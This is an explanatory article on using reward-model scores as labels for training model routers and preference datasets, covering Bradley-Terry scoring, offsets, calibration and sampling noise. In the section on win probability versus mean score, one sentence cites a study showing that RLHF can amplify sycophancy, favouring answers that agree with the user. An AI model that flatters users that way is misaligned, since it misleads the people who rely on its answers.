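# Reward-model scores as labels for comparing language-model outputs, and what one score leaves out

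## Reward models, model routing and preference labels

A reward model is a language model adapted to grade text. It reads a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number that should be higher for better responses. Reward models became standard through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training chatbots to give answers that people prefer. Developers also use the scores as labels. Two language models answer the same prompt, a reward model scores both answers, and the difference between the scores goes into a dataset used to train another system.

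The AI developer Skywork publishes an example alongside one of its reward models. The prompt is a word problem in which Jane has 12 apples, gives 4 to a friend, buys 1 more, and splits what she has equally among herself and her two siblings. One response divides 9 apples among 3 people and gets 3 each. The other also reaches 9 apples, but leaves Jane out of the count, divides by 2 to get 4.5, and concludes that each person gets 4.

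Skywork does not name the models behind the two responses, so suppose that a large, expensive model wrote the correct one and a small, cheap model wrote the wrong one. The reward model, which has 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), scores the large model's response at 0.5625 and the small model's at −8.5. The score gap, the first score minus the second, is 9.0625, so the label is "large model better". An engineer who wants to save money by sending easy prompts to the small model would mark this prompt as one that needs the large model. An engineer who is training a language model would mark the first response as the one to imitate. In both cases the dataset records which response is better but leaves out the reason, which is the wrong response's mistake about Jane's own share.

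### From text to score

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual way to build a reward model. Developers start with a pretrained language model and give it the prompt and response as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network computes a hidden state, a list of typically several thousand numbers that represents the token in its context. The model processes the tokens from left to right, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole text. Developers pass that state from the final layer through a small linear layer, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the products to produce the score. The score has no unit and no upper or lower limit.

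Computing a score therefore takes one pass through the network and generates no text. The main alternative is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare responses, which often writes out an explanation before its verdict. Reward models can also be very small. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, mid-2025) reports that a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 70.9 across seven benchmarks, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge at 70.4. Newer judges are stronger than GPT-4o, but they are also far larger than that reward model.

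The weights come from training on preference pairs. Each pair holds a prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one, and either a person or an LLM judge may supply the preference. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) used an LLM judge, which graded every response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. Liu and colleagues used both people and LLMs. Their annotators checked a small set of pairs by hand, using search engines for facts and running code where correctness depended on it. This produced gold labels, which are trusted labels used to check others. LLMs then labelled more pairs, with similar human-labelled examples included in their prompts. A last, automatic stage supplied most of the final 26 million pairs without human annotation.

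### The Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair records only which response won, while a reward model has to give each response a number. Nearly all developers connect the two with a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns every item a hidden positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of their combined strength. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A wins 75% of the time. Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score s turns this into the logistic function of the score gap:

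P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%. The apple problem's gap of 9.0625 gives 99.99%, which leaves about one chance in 8,600 that a rater would prefer the wrong answer.

Training adjusts the network to make the observed preferences as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of this loss over all pairs:

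loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

When the correct apple answer is marked as chosen, the loss is about 0.0001 and training hardly changes the weights. If an annotator had marked the incorrect answer as chosen, the loss would be about 9.06, and training would change the weights much more, in the direction that reverses the two scores. For a pair with equal scores, the loss is 0.69.

The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes neither the probability nor the loss. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, point out that the added amount could differ from one prompt to the next. In theory, then, training doesn't guarantee that a score means anything on its own or that scores for different prompts can be compared. Skywork's smaller reward model, with 8 billion parameters, scores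 the same two apple answers at 13.6875 and −9.1875. It ranks them in the same order as the larger model, but the two models give the first answer very different scores, 13.6875 and 0.5625.

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats the Bradley–Terry probability as the reward model's confidence in a preference. It is riskier to read it as the share of people who would agree. On that reading, the 8-billion-parameter model's gap of 22.875 would mean that one rater in 8.6 billion, roughly one person on Earth, prefers the wrong apple answer. In *Interpretation of scores*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user sanderland found that an earlier version of the 27-billion-parameter model produced gaps four to five times as large as those of other reward models. On one pair, the formula gave odds of about 13 trillion to one in favour of the response the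 test set listed as worse. The developers replied that they had not rescaled anything, so the large gaps must come from the training data or the loss function. The order of two scores is thus easier to interpret than the gap between them, which depends heavily on the reward model.

### Why engineers label with a reward model

Some prompts do not need a reward model. A short script can check the answer to the apple problem, and tests can check code. Most open-ended prompts have no answer key. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert gives the example of a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, which two chatbots wrote in quite different ways. A checklist would not help much either. Hasanaliyev and colleagues observe that open-ended answers vary along so many dimensions that naming and scoring each in advance would be onerous, especially for something as hard to define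 as helpfulness. A reward model instead learns an overall standard of "good" from the preferences in its training data.

People can make such comparisons, and they find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. But human preference data is expensive and slow to collect. Lambert puts a typical contract at about $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away while buyer and vendor settle on a method. Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues (2025) note in *Doing More with Less*, a survey of routing methods, that evaluating thousands of queries by hand takes long and intense work, and that evaluators bring their own preferences and gaps in expertise to it.

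Feng, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) trained *IPR*, a routing system at Amazon, on about 1.5 million prompts. To check the finished system on 895 prompts, they had annotators read each of nine models' answers three times, about 24,000 readings in all. They call human annotation the gold standard but rule it out on cost for the training labels, which they take from the same 27-billion-parameter reward model that scored Jane's apples. In their tests, rankings of models by reward score agreed with human rankings 85% of the time. That is decent support for the method, although a ranking of models can be right even when a fair number of the labels on single prompts are wrong.

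### Routing labels and training labels

A router is a small model that reads a prompt and chooses which language model should answer it, before any answer is generated. Routers are used to save money. In 2025 Feng and colleagues reported that a strong model in Anthropic's Claude family cost 12 times as much as a light one. Varangot-Reille and colleagues define the router's task as choosing the model with the best expected performance among those that fit the budget. They distinguish this from a cascade, in which the small model always answers first and the system calls a larger one if the answer looks poor, so some prompts are answered twice. A router avoids the second answer but has to choose from the prompt alone. To make the routing labels it is trained on, engineers have both models answer a large collection of prompts, score the answers with a reward model, and attach the result to each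 prompt. Jane's problem becomes one training example, the text of the question with the label "large". Once the router is in service, it needs neither the answers nor the reward model.

When labels are used to train a language model, each label marks one response in a pair as chosen and the other as rejected. Training makes the model more likely to produce text like the chosen response than like the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, trains on such pairs directly. *ActiveUltraFeedback* uses pairs labeled by an LLM judge both for DPO and to train new reward models. Reward-model scores can also be used to select which pairs enter a dataset. To assemble the roughly 80,000 pairs behind its 27-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork first trained a preliminary reward model on three of its sources. It then used that model to score pairs from a fourth source, the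 safety dataset WildGuard, and kept only those in which the chosen response outscored the rejected one.

### Quality and semantic consistency

Two responses to the same prompt are semantically consistent if they say the same thing. Semantic consistency is a relation between two texts, and it is silent on whether either of them is any good. Two examples keep it apart from quality:

- Good answers, different content: one goldfish poem is about a fish that finds endless wonders in a small bowl, the other about a fish with three seconds of memory.
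- Same content, both wrong: one model answers that each person gets 4 apples, and another that everybody ends up with four.

If a reader likes the two poems equally, both examples are ties. A tie is a pair of equally good responses, whether or not they say the same thing, and an accurate reward model would give the two responses in each pair nearly equal scores. But consistent answers don't always tie. In an example from Lambert, an annotator prefers an answer that names Paris and adds a few words of history over one that says only "Paris".

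How often ties appear in preference data depends partly on the rating scale. Some annotation forms use a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. For early versions of Claude, Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so forces a choice. Most developers then reduce the rating to chosen and rejected, whatever the scale. The Bradley–Terry model has no separate outcome for a tie and can only give each response a probability of one half of being preferred.

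Internal coherence, or whether the parts of a single response fit together, is another separate property. The wrong apple answer is also incoherent, because the result is 4.5 apples each but 4 are then handed out. A reader can spot that without a second response to compare.

### The complaint against a single score

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ConsRoute*, a study of routing between models on phones and in data centres, object that score-based labels compress the text twice. The first step turns a response into a single number, which Lambert says has to cover helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotators' culture and the interface they happened to use. The second step keeps only the difference between two numbers, so two excellent answers can get the same label as two terrible ones. A gap near zero may mean that the models gave the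 same correct answer, made the same mistake, or contradicted each other in equally polished prose. The last case worries Qiao and colleagues most, because a router that learns from such a label will send similar prompts to the small model even if the small model's answer was factually wrong.

Any label discards most of what it describes, so losing information is not a fault in itself. A router only has to choose a model, and a user who gets a different but equally good goldfish poem has lost nothing. The loss matters only if outputs with similar scores often differ in ways that should have changed the router's choice, and if a label that kept more of the text would have captured those differences.

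## From two responses to one label

After a reward model scores each language model's answer to a prompt, a short formula converts the scores into a label. Engineers choose the formula, and a different choice can reverse the label for the same responses and scores.

They also choose how many answers to collect. A language model picks each token at random, according to probabilities it computes, so it can answer the same prompt differently each time. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. Most datasets don't capture this variation. *R2-Router* (2026) points out that existing routing benchmarks contain only one response per model and prompt.

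Suppose that a small model and a large model each answer one prompt twice. The small model's responses score 2.1 and 0.4, and the large model's score 2.6 and 1.0. An engineer who collects one response from each model will end up with one of four possible pairs:

| Small model's score | Large model's score | Score gap (large − small) | Label from the sign | Label with a margin of 1 | Large model's win probability |
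|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 2.6 | 0.5 | large | small | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 | large | large | 0.90 |
| 2.1 | 1.0 | −1.1 | small | small | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | large | small | 0.65 |

### Labels from one response per model

The simplest label is the sign of the score gap:

label = "large" if s(large) − s(small) > 0, otherwise "small"

Three of the four pairs give the label "large". The third pair gives "small" because it compares the large model's weaker response with the small model's better one. These are hard labels, and they depend on which samples the engineer drew.

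An early routing study, by Ding, Mallick and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid LLM*, used labels of this kind, although the scores came from BARTScore, an older automatic measure of text quality, and not from a reward model. In their data, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters matched or beat GPT-3.5-turbo on only about 20% of prompts. When the large model is much stronger, almost every prompt gets the label "large", and a router sees few examples of prompts that the small model can handle. Ding and colleagues therefore allowed the small model to fall short by a margin t:

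label = "small" if s(small) ≥ s(large) − t, otherwise "large"

With t = 1, three of the four pairs get the label "small". The margin is how much quality an engineer will give up to save money, so it should depend on prices. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), a review of routing methods, similarly says that engineers have to reset the cutoffs routers apply to their estimates whenever the price difference between models changes, even if answer quality stays the same.

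The sign of the score gap is the same whether the gap is 0.6 or 2.2. To reflect the gap's size, engineers can use the Bradley–Terry probability, the logistic function of the gap, as a soft label between 0 and 1. This label is 0.65 for a gap of 0.6 and 0.90 for a gap of 2.2, so a router can learn that the first case is much closer.

For a pool of more than two models, the equivalent formula is the softmax, which gives each model a share of 1:

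share of model i = e^(s(i)) / (e^(s(1)) + e^(s(2)) + … + e^(s(n)))

If a third model scores 1.1 on the prompt and the other two score 2.6 and 2.1, the shares are 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. With only two models, the softmax gives the same result as the logistic function. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Routing to the Expert*, made labels this way for a pool of six models, with one response from each. They considered single scores noisy, so they first blended each one with the model's average score on prompts about similar topics:

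adjusted score = β × score + (1 − β) × average score for the topic

The 47,986 prompts carried 6,270 topic tags. Blending scores within a topic reduces the effect of one lucky answer, but it also obscures real differences between prompts on that topic.

### Labels from several responses

A more direct way to reduce the luck is to sample each model several times. The mean score over K responses is

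mean score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

In the example, the small model's mean is 1.25 and the large model's is 1.80. Hasanaliyev and colleagues used a router that predicts each model's mean score. Its targets came from 32 responses by each of five models to each of 4,000 prompts, or 640,000 responses in all. Feng and colleagues also labelled each model separately, with a score between 0 and 1, because a continuous score keeps small differences that a binary preference would lose.

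Alternatively, engineers can compute a win probability for every pair of responses and average the results. This is the estimate that Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Learning How Hard to Think*, used for routing:

label = average of 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(large response) − s(small response)))) over the sampled pairs

The four probabilities in the table average 0.60. For each prompt, Damani and colleagues drew eight responses from each of two Gemma models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, which allows 64 pairs. In a second experiment, they drew four responses per prompt to compare ordinary generation with a slower, guided search that used the same language model.

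Averaging the scores first and then applying the logistic function to the gap of 0.55 gives 0.63 instead of 0.60, because the logistic curve flattens at large gaps. One extremely good or bad response therefore has less effect on the average win probability than on the mean score.

Average win probability and mean score can favour different models. Suppose the small model always scores 0, while the large model scores 1 on nine responses out of ten and −20 on the tenth. The large model's average win probability is 66%, but its mean score is −1.1. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that raters can almost always prefer a response that agrees with the user over one that doesn't, even when agreeing responses have the lower mean score. Win probability is the better measure for an engineer who wants most users to get the better answer, but the mean is better if the main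 worry is rare, very bad responses.

### The offset that depends on the prompt

Bradley–Terry training fixes only the gaps between scores, so all the scores for one prompt can share an arbitrary offset. Adding 5 to all four scores in the example raises the large model's mean score from 1.80 to 6.80 but changes none of the labels in the table. The offset doesn't affect the softmax either. It also doesn't affect Lu and colleagues' blending if every model answers every prompt, because the topic averages of all the models then contain the same offsets.

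The offset does matter when engineers compare scores across prompts. *Lookahead Routing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes labels made with Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model. The procedure rescales the scores in each dataset so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, then marks a response as good if its rescaled score is at least 0.8. If the original scores in a dataset ran from −4 to 4, the cutoff would be 2.4, and only the response that scored 2.6 would pass. If a response to any prompt in the dataset scored 6, the cutoff would rise to 4, and all four responses would fail. If a prompt had a high offset, every model's response to it could also pass, regardless of quality.

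Scores differ between kinds of prompt. In *Fixing It in Post* (2025), an analysis of the data used to train chatbots, most scores from an 8-billion-parameter reward model fell between −6 and 6, but maths and coding responses almost never scored below 0. Keeping only responses that score above 0 or 1 would leave a dataset dominated by those two subjects. *Fixing It in Post* attributes the high scores to clear prompts and good responses. But the pattern would be the same if the reward model had a higher offset for maths and coding prompts, whatever the quality of the responses, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

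In practice the offsets may be less arbitrary than the theory allows. Hasanaliyev and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find that they could predict mean scores from the prompt alone. They speculate that reward models may settle on one scale because their training data contain many prompts with only a few responses each, or because refusals to answer get low scores whatever the prompt. Their result doesn't rule out offsets, since an offset that varied by topic would also be predictable from the prompt.

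Developers can limit the offset during training. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, includes a penalty on the square of the two scores' sum, which pulls each pair towards an average of zero. The penalty helps when several reward models score the same response, because different offsets could be mistaken for disagreement about quality. But it does not make scores comparable across pairs. With a strong penalty, a pair of excellent responses and a pair of terrible ones would both end up with scores around zero.

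Subtraction also fails to remove an offset that depends on which model wrote the response. *CHARM* (2025) used a Skywork reward model to score responses from 24 language models, then compared the implied win rates with those from human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between chatbots' answers. The reward model overvalued some models. If a reward model scored the small model's responses in the example 0.6 too high, correcting the error would add 0.6 to every gap and raise the large model's average win probability from 0.60 to 0.71. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) reports a related error in process reward models, which score the separate steps of a solution. They overestimated the chance that a solution would succeed, more so for weaker language models. A router trained on such labels would send the small model too many prompts.

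### Scale, calibration and thresholds

Multiplying every score by 5 keeps the sign of each gap but changes the soft labels. In the example, the average win probability rises from 0.60 to 0.72. At still larger scales, it approaches 0.75, the share of pairs in which the large model scores higher, because each pair's probability moves towards 0 or 1. Soft labels from a reward model with very large gaps are therefore nearly the same as hard labels. Rescaling also affects margins, since a margin of 1 on the new scale equals a margin of 0.2 on the original. This matters in practice because the gaps sanderland measured for one Skywork model were four to five times as large as those for other reward models.

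In principle, disagreement among annotators sets the scale of the scores in Bradley–Terry training. If 90% of them prefer one response, the best-fitting score gap is 2.2, whatever the subject. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry formula from a more general model. The derivation shows that the formula assumes the difference in quality between two responses varies randomly around the score gap, following a logistic distribution with the same width for every pair. But real training data often contain only one judgement per pair. If the judgements never conflict, the loss keeps falling as the gaps grow, so the scale depends partly on when developers stop training.

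Whether the resulting probabilities are right is a question of calibration. A reward model is well calibrated if raters prefer the first response in about 70% of the pairs to which it gives a probability of 0.7. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the predictions into bins and averages the mismatch:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of pairs in the bin) × |actual win rate − average predicted probability|

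*RewardUQ* reports errors below 0.1 for reward models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, so their probabilities were off by less than 10 percentage points on average. The smaller models were slightly overconfident when they made a firm prediction.

Engineers can correct the scale afterwards with a method called Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, to pairs with known preferences:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × score gap + b)))

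A value of a below 1 shrinks the gaps. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, the average win probability in the example falls from 0.60 to 0.56. *WildReward* (2026) fitted a and b on half of a test set and found a calibration error below 3% on the other half. Its reward model also became more accurate when the researchers discarded pairs with small gaps, which supports using a threshold to filter out doubtful labels.

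These are averages over many prompts, though, and using a fixed threshold assumes that a gap means the same thing on each of them. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and found that the relation between a response's score and its rank among the 100 varied from prompt to prompt. A gap of 1 could therefore separate an average response from one of the best on one prompt, and two responses of almost equal rank on another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends calibrating reward scores before using them for routing or safety decisions. Platt scaling is one way to do this, but it applies the same a and b to every prompt, so it cannot correct differences between prompts.

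### Noise from sampling

Even a perfectly calibrated score describes only the response that the model happened to write. Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions*, measured how often this changes a routing label. They took 200 prompts from each of three datasets: GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions), MATH-500 (maths problems) and DROP-800 (questions about a passage that require steps such as counting or arithmetic). GPT-4o rewrote each prompt in five ways meant to preserve its meaning, and six language models answered every rewrite five times, giving 25 answers per model for each prompt.

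For each of the 25 draws, the researchers named a winner, the model with the highest value of

quality − 0.05 × cost

where the most expensive response in the dataset has a cost of 1. The winner changed at least once on 97.0% of GPQA prompts, 66.5% of DROP-800 prompts and 64.5% of MATH-500 prompts. These "winner flip rates" are less dramatic than they look, because one unusual draw out of 25 counts as a flip. If each draw had an independent 4% chance of naming a different winner, about 64% of prompts would flip.

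On DROP-800, the winner of a single draw differed 47.1% of the time from the model that did best on average over all 25 draws. A dataset built from single responses would therefore have given nearly half of its prompts a different label.

The rule for choosing winners may explain part of this. Suppose an expensive model is always right and five cheaper ones are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another. At least one cheaper model is almost always right and wins because it costs less, so the expensive model almost never wins despite having the best average. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* warns that labels from single responses can be systematically wrong. In this example they would be, and adding more prompts would not remove the bias. If engineers recorded each model's score instead of the winner, the errors would tend to average out.

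On GPQA and MATH-500, most of the variation came from differences between repeated answers to the same wording. On DROP-800, rewording the question contributed about as much variation as repeating it. Lowering the temperature did not reliably reduce flips. Flip rates ranged from 70% to 90% at temperatures between 0.3 and 0.9, with no steady trend. Some of the GPQA flips may come from faulty rewrites. An automatic check flagged 29% of the GPQA training rewrites for low similarity or altered numbers, compared with 4% for DROP-800. Lai and colleagues note that the check is conservative and can flag harmless changes to scientific notation.

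Their remedy, DARS (distribution-aware routing supervision), replaces the single result with a summary of all the draws:

U = mean quality − λ × mean cost − β × standard deviation of quality

λ is set to 0.05 and β to 0.2. A model that answers correctly 80% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.4, so the penalty for unreliability lowers its U by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The label can be the model with the highest U, or a softmax over the U values when several models have similar values.

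Lai and colleagues trained seven kinds of router on both types of label. DARS did better in 40 of 42 comparisons, with an average gain of about 0.018 in quality minus the cost charge. For one router they measured the two effects separately, and the penalty for variability contributed more than averaging did. Three rewrites with three answers each worked nearly as well as the full 25 draws, but that is still nine times as many responses for a modest gain. The comparison doesn't show whether spending the money on more prompts would have helped more, because the number of prompts stayed at 200 per dataset.

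Some tasks need much less repetition. *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of routing for models that call software tools, ran each model 20 times per query and used the fraction of correct responses as the label. Most fractions were close to 0 or 1, so using these soft labels made little difference. The exceptions came mainly from long conversations, where around 30% of the fractions fell in the middle.

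Lai and colleagues scored answers with task metrics, such as accuracy or overlap with a known correct answer, so the noise they measured comes from sampling. A reward model adds its own error, for example when its score changes because someone merely reworded a response. That error can be large. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on pairs for which people had chosen a clear winner. A public reward model agreed with the human choice on 57% of coding pairs and 71% of maths pairs, and a proprietary one agreed on 74% and 88%. Drawing more responses would reduce the sampling noise but would not correct a reward model that consistently prefers the wrong kind of answer.

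## Training a router on reward-model labels

Once every prompt has a label, engineers can train the router without the responses. The router starts from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a prompt's content. Prompts on similar subjects have similar embeddings. Hasanaliyev and colleagues used an off-the-shelf embedding model with fewer than half a billion parameters, which turns each prompt into 1,024 numbers. Many other groups take a small language model from the BERT family, which processes text but doesn't generate it, and train it further as part of the router.

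### From prompt to choice

In the simplest design, each language model in the pool has its own linear predictor. It multiplies each number v in the embedding by a learned weight w and adds the products:

predicted mean score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄v₁₀₂₄

The target is the mean score of that language model's sampled responses to the prompt. Training minimises

loss = average of (predicted score − actual mean score)² + penalty × (w₁² + … + w₁₀₂₄²)

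The second term penalises large weights, which makes this a ridge regression. Without it, 1,024 weights could fit much of the noise in Hasanaliyev and colleagues' 2,000 training prompts.

If the label is instead y, the probability that the large model wins, the router outputs its own probability p. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

loss = −(y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p))

For a label of 0.60, the loss is lowest when p is 0.60. Hard labels can lead to the same prediction: if ten prompts look identical to the router, and six are labeled "large" and four "small", the best p for all ten is 0.60. A router therefore learns the average label of prompts that look alike to it. This reduces the effect of random variation between single samples, but it doesn't correct a reward model's consistent mistakes.

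To turn predictions into choices, engineers set a threshold or a price. A router that predicts win probabilities picks the large model whenever p reaches a cutoff, and a higher cutoff saves more money. A router that predicts scores picks the model with the highest value of

predicted mean score − λ × cost

In the earlier example, the small model's mean score was 1.25 and the large model's was 1.80. Suppose the router predicts both correctly, and the large model costs 12 units per answer and the small one 1. With λ = 0.02, the values are 1.23 for the small model and 1.56 for the large one, so the router picks the large model. With λ = 0.1, the values are 1.15 and 0.60, so it picks the small model.

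Engineers can change the cutoff or λ without retraining, so researchers usually test a router at many settings and plot quality against cost. The right λ depends on the reward model's scale. If the score gaps are five times as large, λ must be too for the router to make the same choices.

Routing saves little if the router can't tell easy prompts from hard ones. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* gives an example in which the small model is right 90% of the time, the large model is right 99% of the time, and the router can't distinguish between prompts. A router that predicts 90% for the small model on every prompt is perfectly calibrated, but to reach an average accuracy of 98%, it has to send 89% of prompts, chosen at random, to the large model. If the large model costs 25 times as much, this saves only about 11%. A router that could identify the 10% of prompts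 on which the small model fails would send only those to the large model, saving about 86% with an accuracy of at least 99%.

### Early routers

*Hybrid LLM* trained a BERT-style router on the BARTScore labels described earlier, which depend on how likely a separate language model is to produce each response. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) point out in *RouteLLM* that *Hybrid LLM* tested the router on held-out prompts from its training dataset, MixInstruct, so the results don't show whether it would work on other kinds of prompts.

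Lu and colleagues had already used a reward model for this purpose in 2023. Their router, Zooter, has 86 million parameters and chooses among six 13-billion-parameter models built on Llama. Because the models are the same size, Zooter is meant to improve answers rather than lower cost. Its labels are the softmax shares of the six scores, and its loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the router's predicted shares are from the label's.

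Lu and colleagues graded Zooter with GPT-4 on three sets of open-ended prompts, and against known answers on tests of knowledge, maths and coding. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades, Zooter scored 7.11 out of 10, and Llama-2-Chat, which they considered the best single model on average, scored 6.72. But WizardLM, another model in the pool, scored 7.15 on MT-Bench and 44.2% on the tests with known answers, where Zooter scored 34.2%. Zooter was clearly ahead of WizardLM on only one of the four groups of tests, so always using WizardLM would have worked about as well or better.

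The labels were probably part of the problem. Lu and colleagues also had reward models and other graders choose among all six finished answers. On the tests with known answers, the reward model that labelled Zooter's training data scored 38.6%, and the best of the five graders scored 40.1%. Both are below WizardLM's 44.2% and far below the 75.3% a perfect grader would have scored. A router that imitates such choices will learn to avoid the better model on some maths and coding prompts. Reward models have improved since 2023, but the risk remains on any subject where they are weak.

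Zooter's router improved when its training labels were averaged over similar prompts. Measured by average rank across all the tests, where lower is better, hard labels gave 2.31 and soft labels from single prompts gave 2.34, so soft labels alone did not help. Replacing each prompt's label with the average for its topic tags improved the rank to 2.06, and a blend with 70% of the weight on the tag averages improved it to 1.97.

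Ong and colleagues object that a router trained on reward scores can inherit the reward model's biases, so they relied mainly on human votes. They started with 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, but each pair of models accounted for less than 0.1% of them on average. To get enough comparisons, they sorted the models into ten tiers by leaderboard score and treated the top two tiers as "strong" and the third as "weak". They kept each prompt and the winner, and discarded the responses.

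The votes were still sparse, so Ong and colleagues added about 1,500 multiple-choice questions with known answers and 120,000 comparisons that GPT-4 had judged, at a cost of about $700. Their routers more than halved costs on public benchmarks with little loss of quality, and they also worked for pairs of models outside the training data. In one example, the router recovers half of the quality difference between the weak and strong models by sending 37% of prompts to the strong one, compared with the 50% that random routing would need.

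### Choosing a model and a number of samples

One model can win most comparisons in larger pools too. In *BEST-Route*, Ding, Mallick and colleagues (2025) tested a router that predicts the best of eight models for each prompt. It sent nearly everything to GPT-4o and saved only 0.07% compared with always using that model. To avoid this, they let a cheap model answer several times and kept its best response. At the prices they used, GPT-4o cost $15 per million output tokens and Llama 3.1 8B cost $0.61, so five Llama responses cost about a fifth as much as one GPT-4o response of similar length.

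The labels come from ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Ding and colleagues collected 20 responses from each model to each of 10,000 prompts. For every cheap model and every number of samples n, the label is

probability that ArmoRM scores the model's best response out of n at least as high as GPT-4o's response

A BERT-style network with 44 million parameters reads the prompt and predicts all of these probabilities together, using cross-entropy loss. In service, the system works in three steps:

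1. It discards every combination of model and n whose predicted probability falls below a threshold.
2. It estimates the cost of the others from each model's average answer length and picks the cheapest. If none is left, it uses GPT-4o.
3. If n is more than 1, a smaller reward model with 300 million parameters picks the response to return. Ding and colleagues trained this model to reproduce ArmoRM's rankings.

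With up to five samples, BEST-Route cut costs by 60% while the average ArmoRM score fell by 0.8%. At the same saving, the score fell by 5.1% with an older type of router, which predicts which models can answer and picks the cheapest. On MT-Bench, whose prompts were not in the training data, BEST-Route's score fell by 1.6%.

A loss of 0.8% is hard to translate into a difference in quality. Ding and colleagues show two answers to a question about whether fever is normal during an illness. Both explain that fever helps the body fight infection, but only one adds when to see a doctor. ArmoRM scores that answer 0.127 and the other 0.112, a difference of 12%. If every prompt were like this, an average loss of 0.8% would mean that about one user in 15 got the answer that omits when to see a doctor.

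The percentage also depends on where the scale's zero is. ArmoRM scores run from −1 to 1. Adding 1 to every score wouldn't change any rankings, but it would shrink the difference between the two fever answers from 12% to 1.3%. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* recommends stating losses in units that matter to the user, such as percentage points of accuracy. Even a percentage of an accuracy figure can mislead. If the large model is right 99% of the time, a router that keeps "95% of its quality" is right about 94% of the time, so it makes nearly six times as many errors.

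An average can also hide errors concentrated in one topic. The same review describes a small model that is right on 99% of prompts but fails on every question about one kind of drug interaction. A router that sent every prompt to that model would still meet a target of 99% average accuracy.

### Predicting each model's expected score

Hasanaliyev and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a single number can support good routing, because their router is so simple. It has one linear predictor per language model, trained on the mean scores described earlier. The five models came from the Llama and Gemma families, and the prompts covered general chat, instruction following, maths and coding. They repeated the experiment with three reward models.

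They measured the accuracy of the predictions with R², the share of the variation in mean scores that the predictions explain. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Across all 2,000 test prompts, R² depended on the reward model:

| Reward model | R² across the five language models |
|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0.46 to 0.59 |
| GRM-2B | 0.29 to 0.45 |
| InternLM | 0.22 to 0.44 |

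Some of this predictive accuracy comes from telling one kind of prompt from another. Within maths prompts, R² for the OpenAssistant scores fell to between 0.19 and 0.34. For the GRM-2B scores, it was close to zero for three of the five models and negative for a fourth, meaning the predictions were worse than guessing the average score.

A router has to pick the model that will score higher on a prompt, and R² doesn't directly measure how well a predictor supports that choice. If a predictor overestimates both models' scores by the same amount, R² falls but the choice stays the same. Predicting how both models' scores shift together from topic to topic could also raise R² without helping the router. Hasanaliyev and colleagues therefore also used the predictions to guess which of two models would write the higher-scoring response. The predictions worked about as well as classifiers trained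 directly on comparisons between the two models.

Separate predictors are also easier to maintain. A pool of five models has ten pairs, and a sixth model adds five more. With one predictor per model, engineers only need to collect and score the new model's responses.

The method relies on mean scores and win probabilities favouring the same model, which they do if each model's scores stay close to their mean. Hasanaliyev and colleagues prove that if σ bounds the spread of both models' scores (technically, if the scores are σ²-subgaussian), then

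P(A's response scores higher than B's) ≥ 1 − e^(−(mean of A − mean of B)² / (4σ²))

when A has the higher mean. If the means are 3σ apart, A wins at least 89% of the time. If they are only σ apart, the guarantee falls to 22%, which is of no practical use, although the true win rate may be much higher.

The routing test subtracted λ times each model's cost from its predicted score and measured regret, the difference in mean score between the best model for a prompt and the model the router chose. One comparison shuffled the router's choices among the prompts. The shuffled version used each model as often as the router did and cost the same, so the router could only beat it by matching prompts to models. For all three reward models, the router did better than the shuffled version, random choice and any single model.

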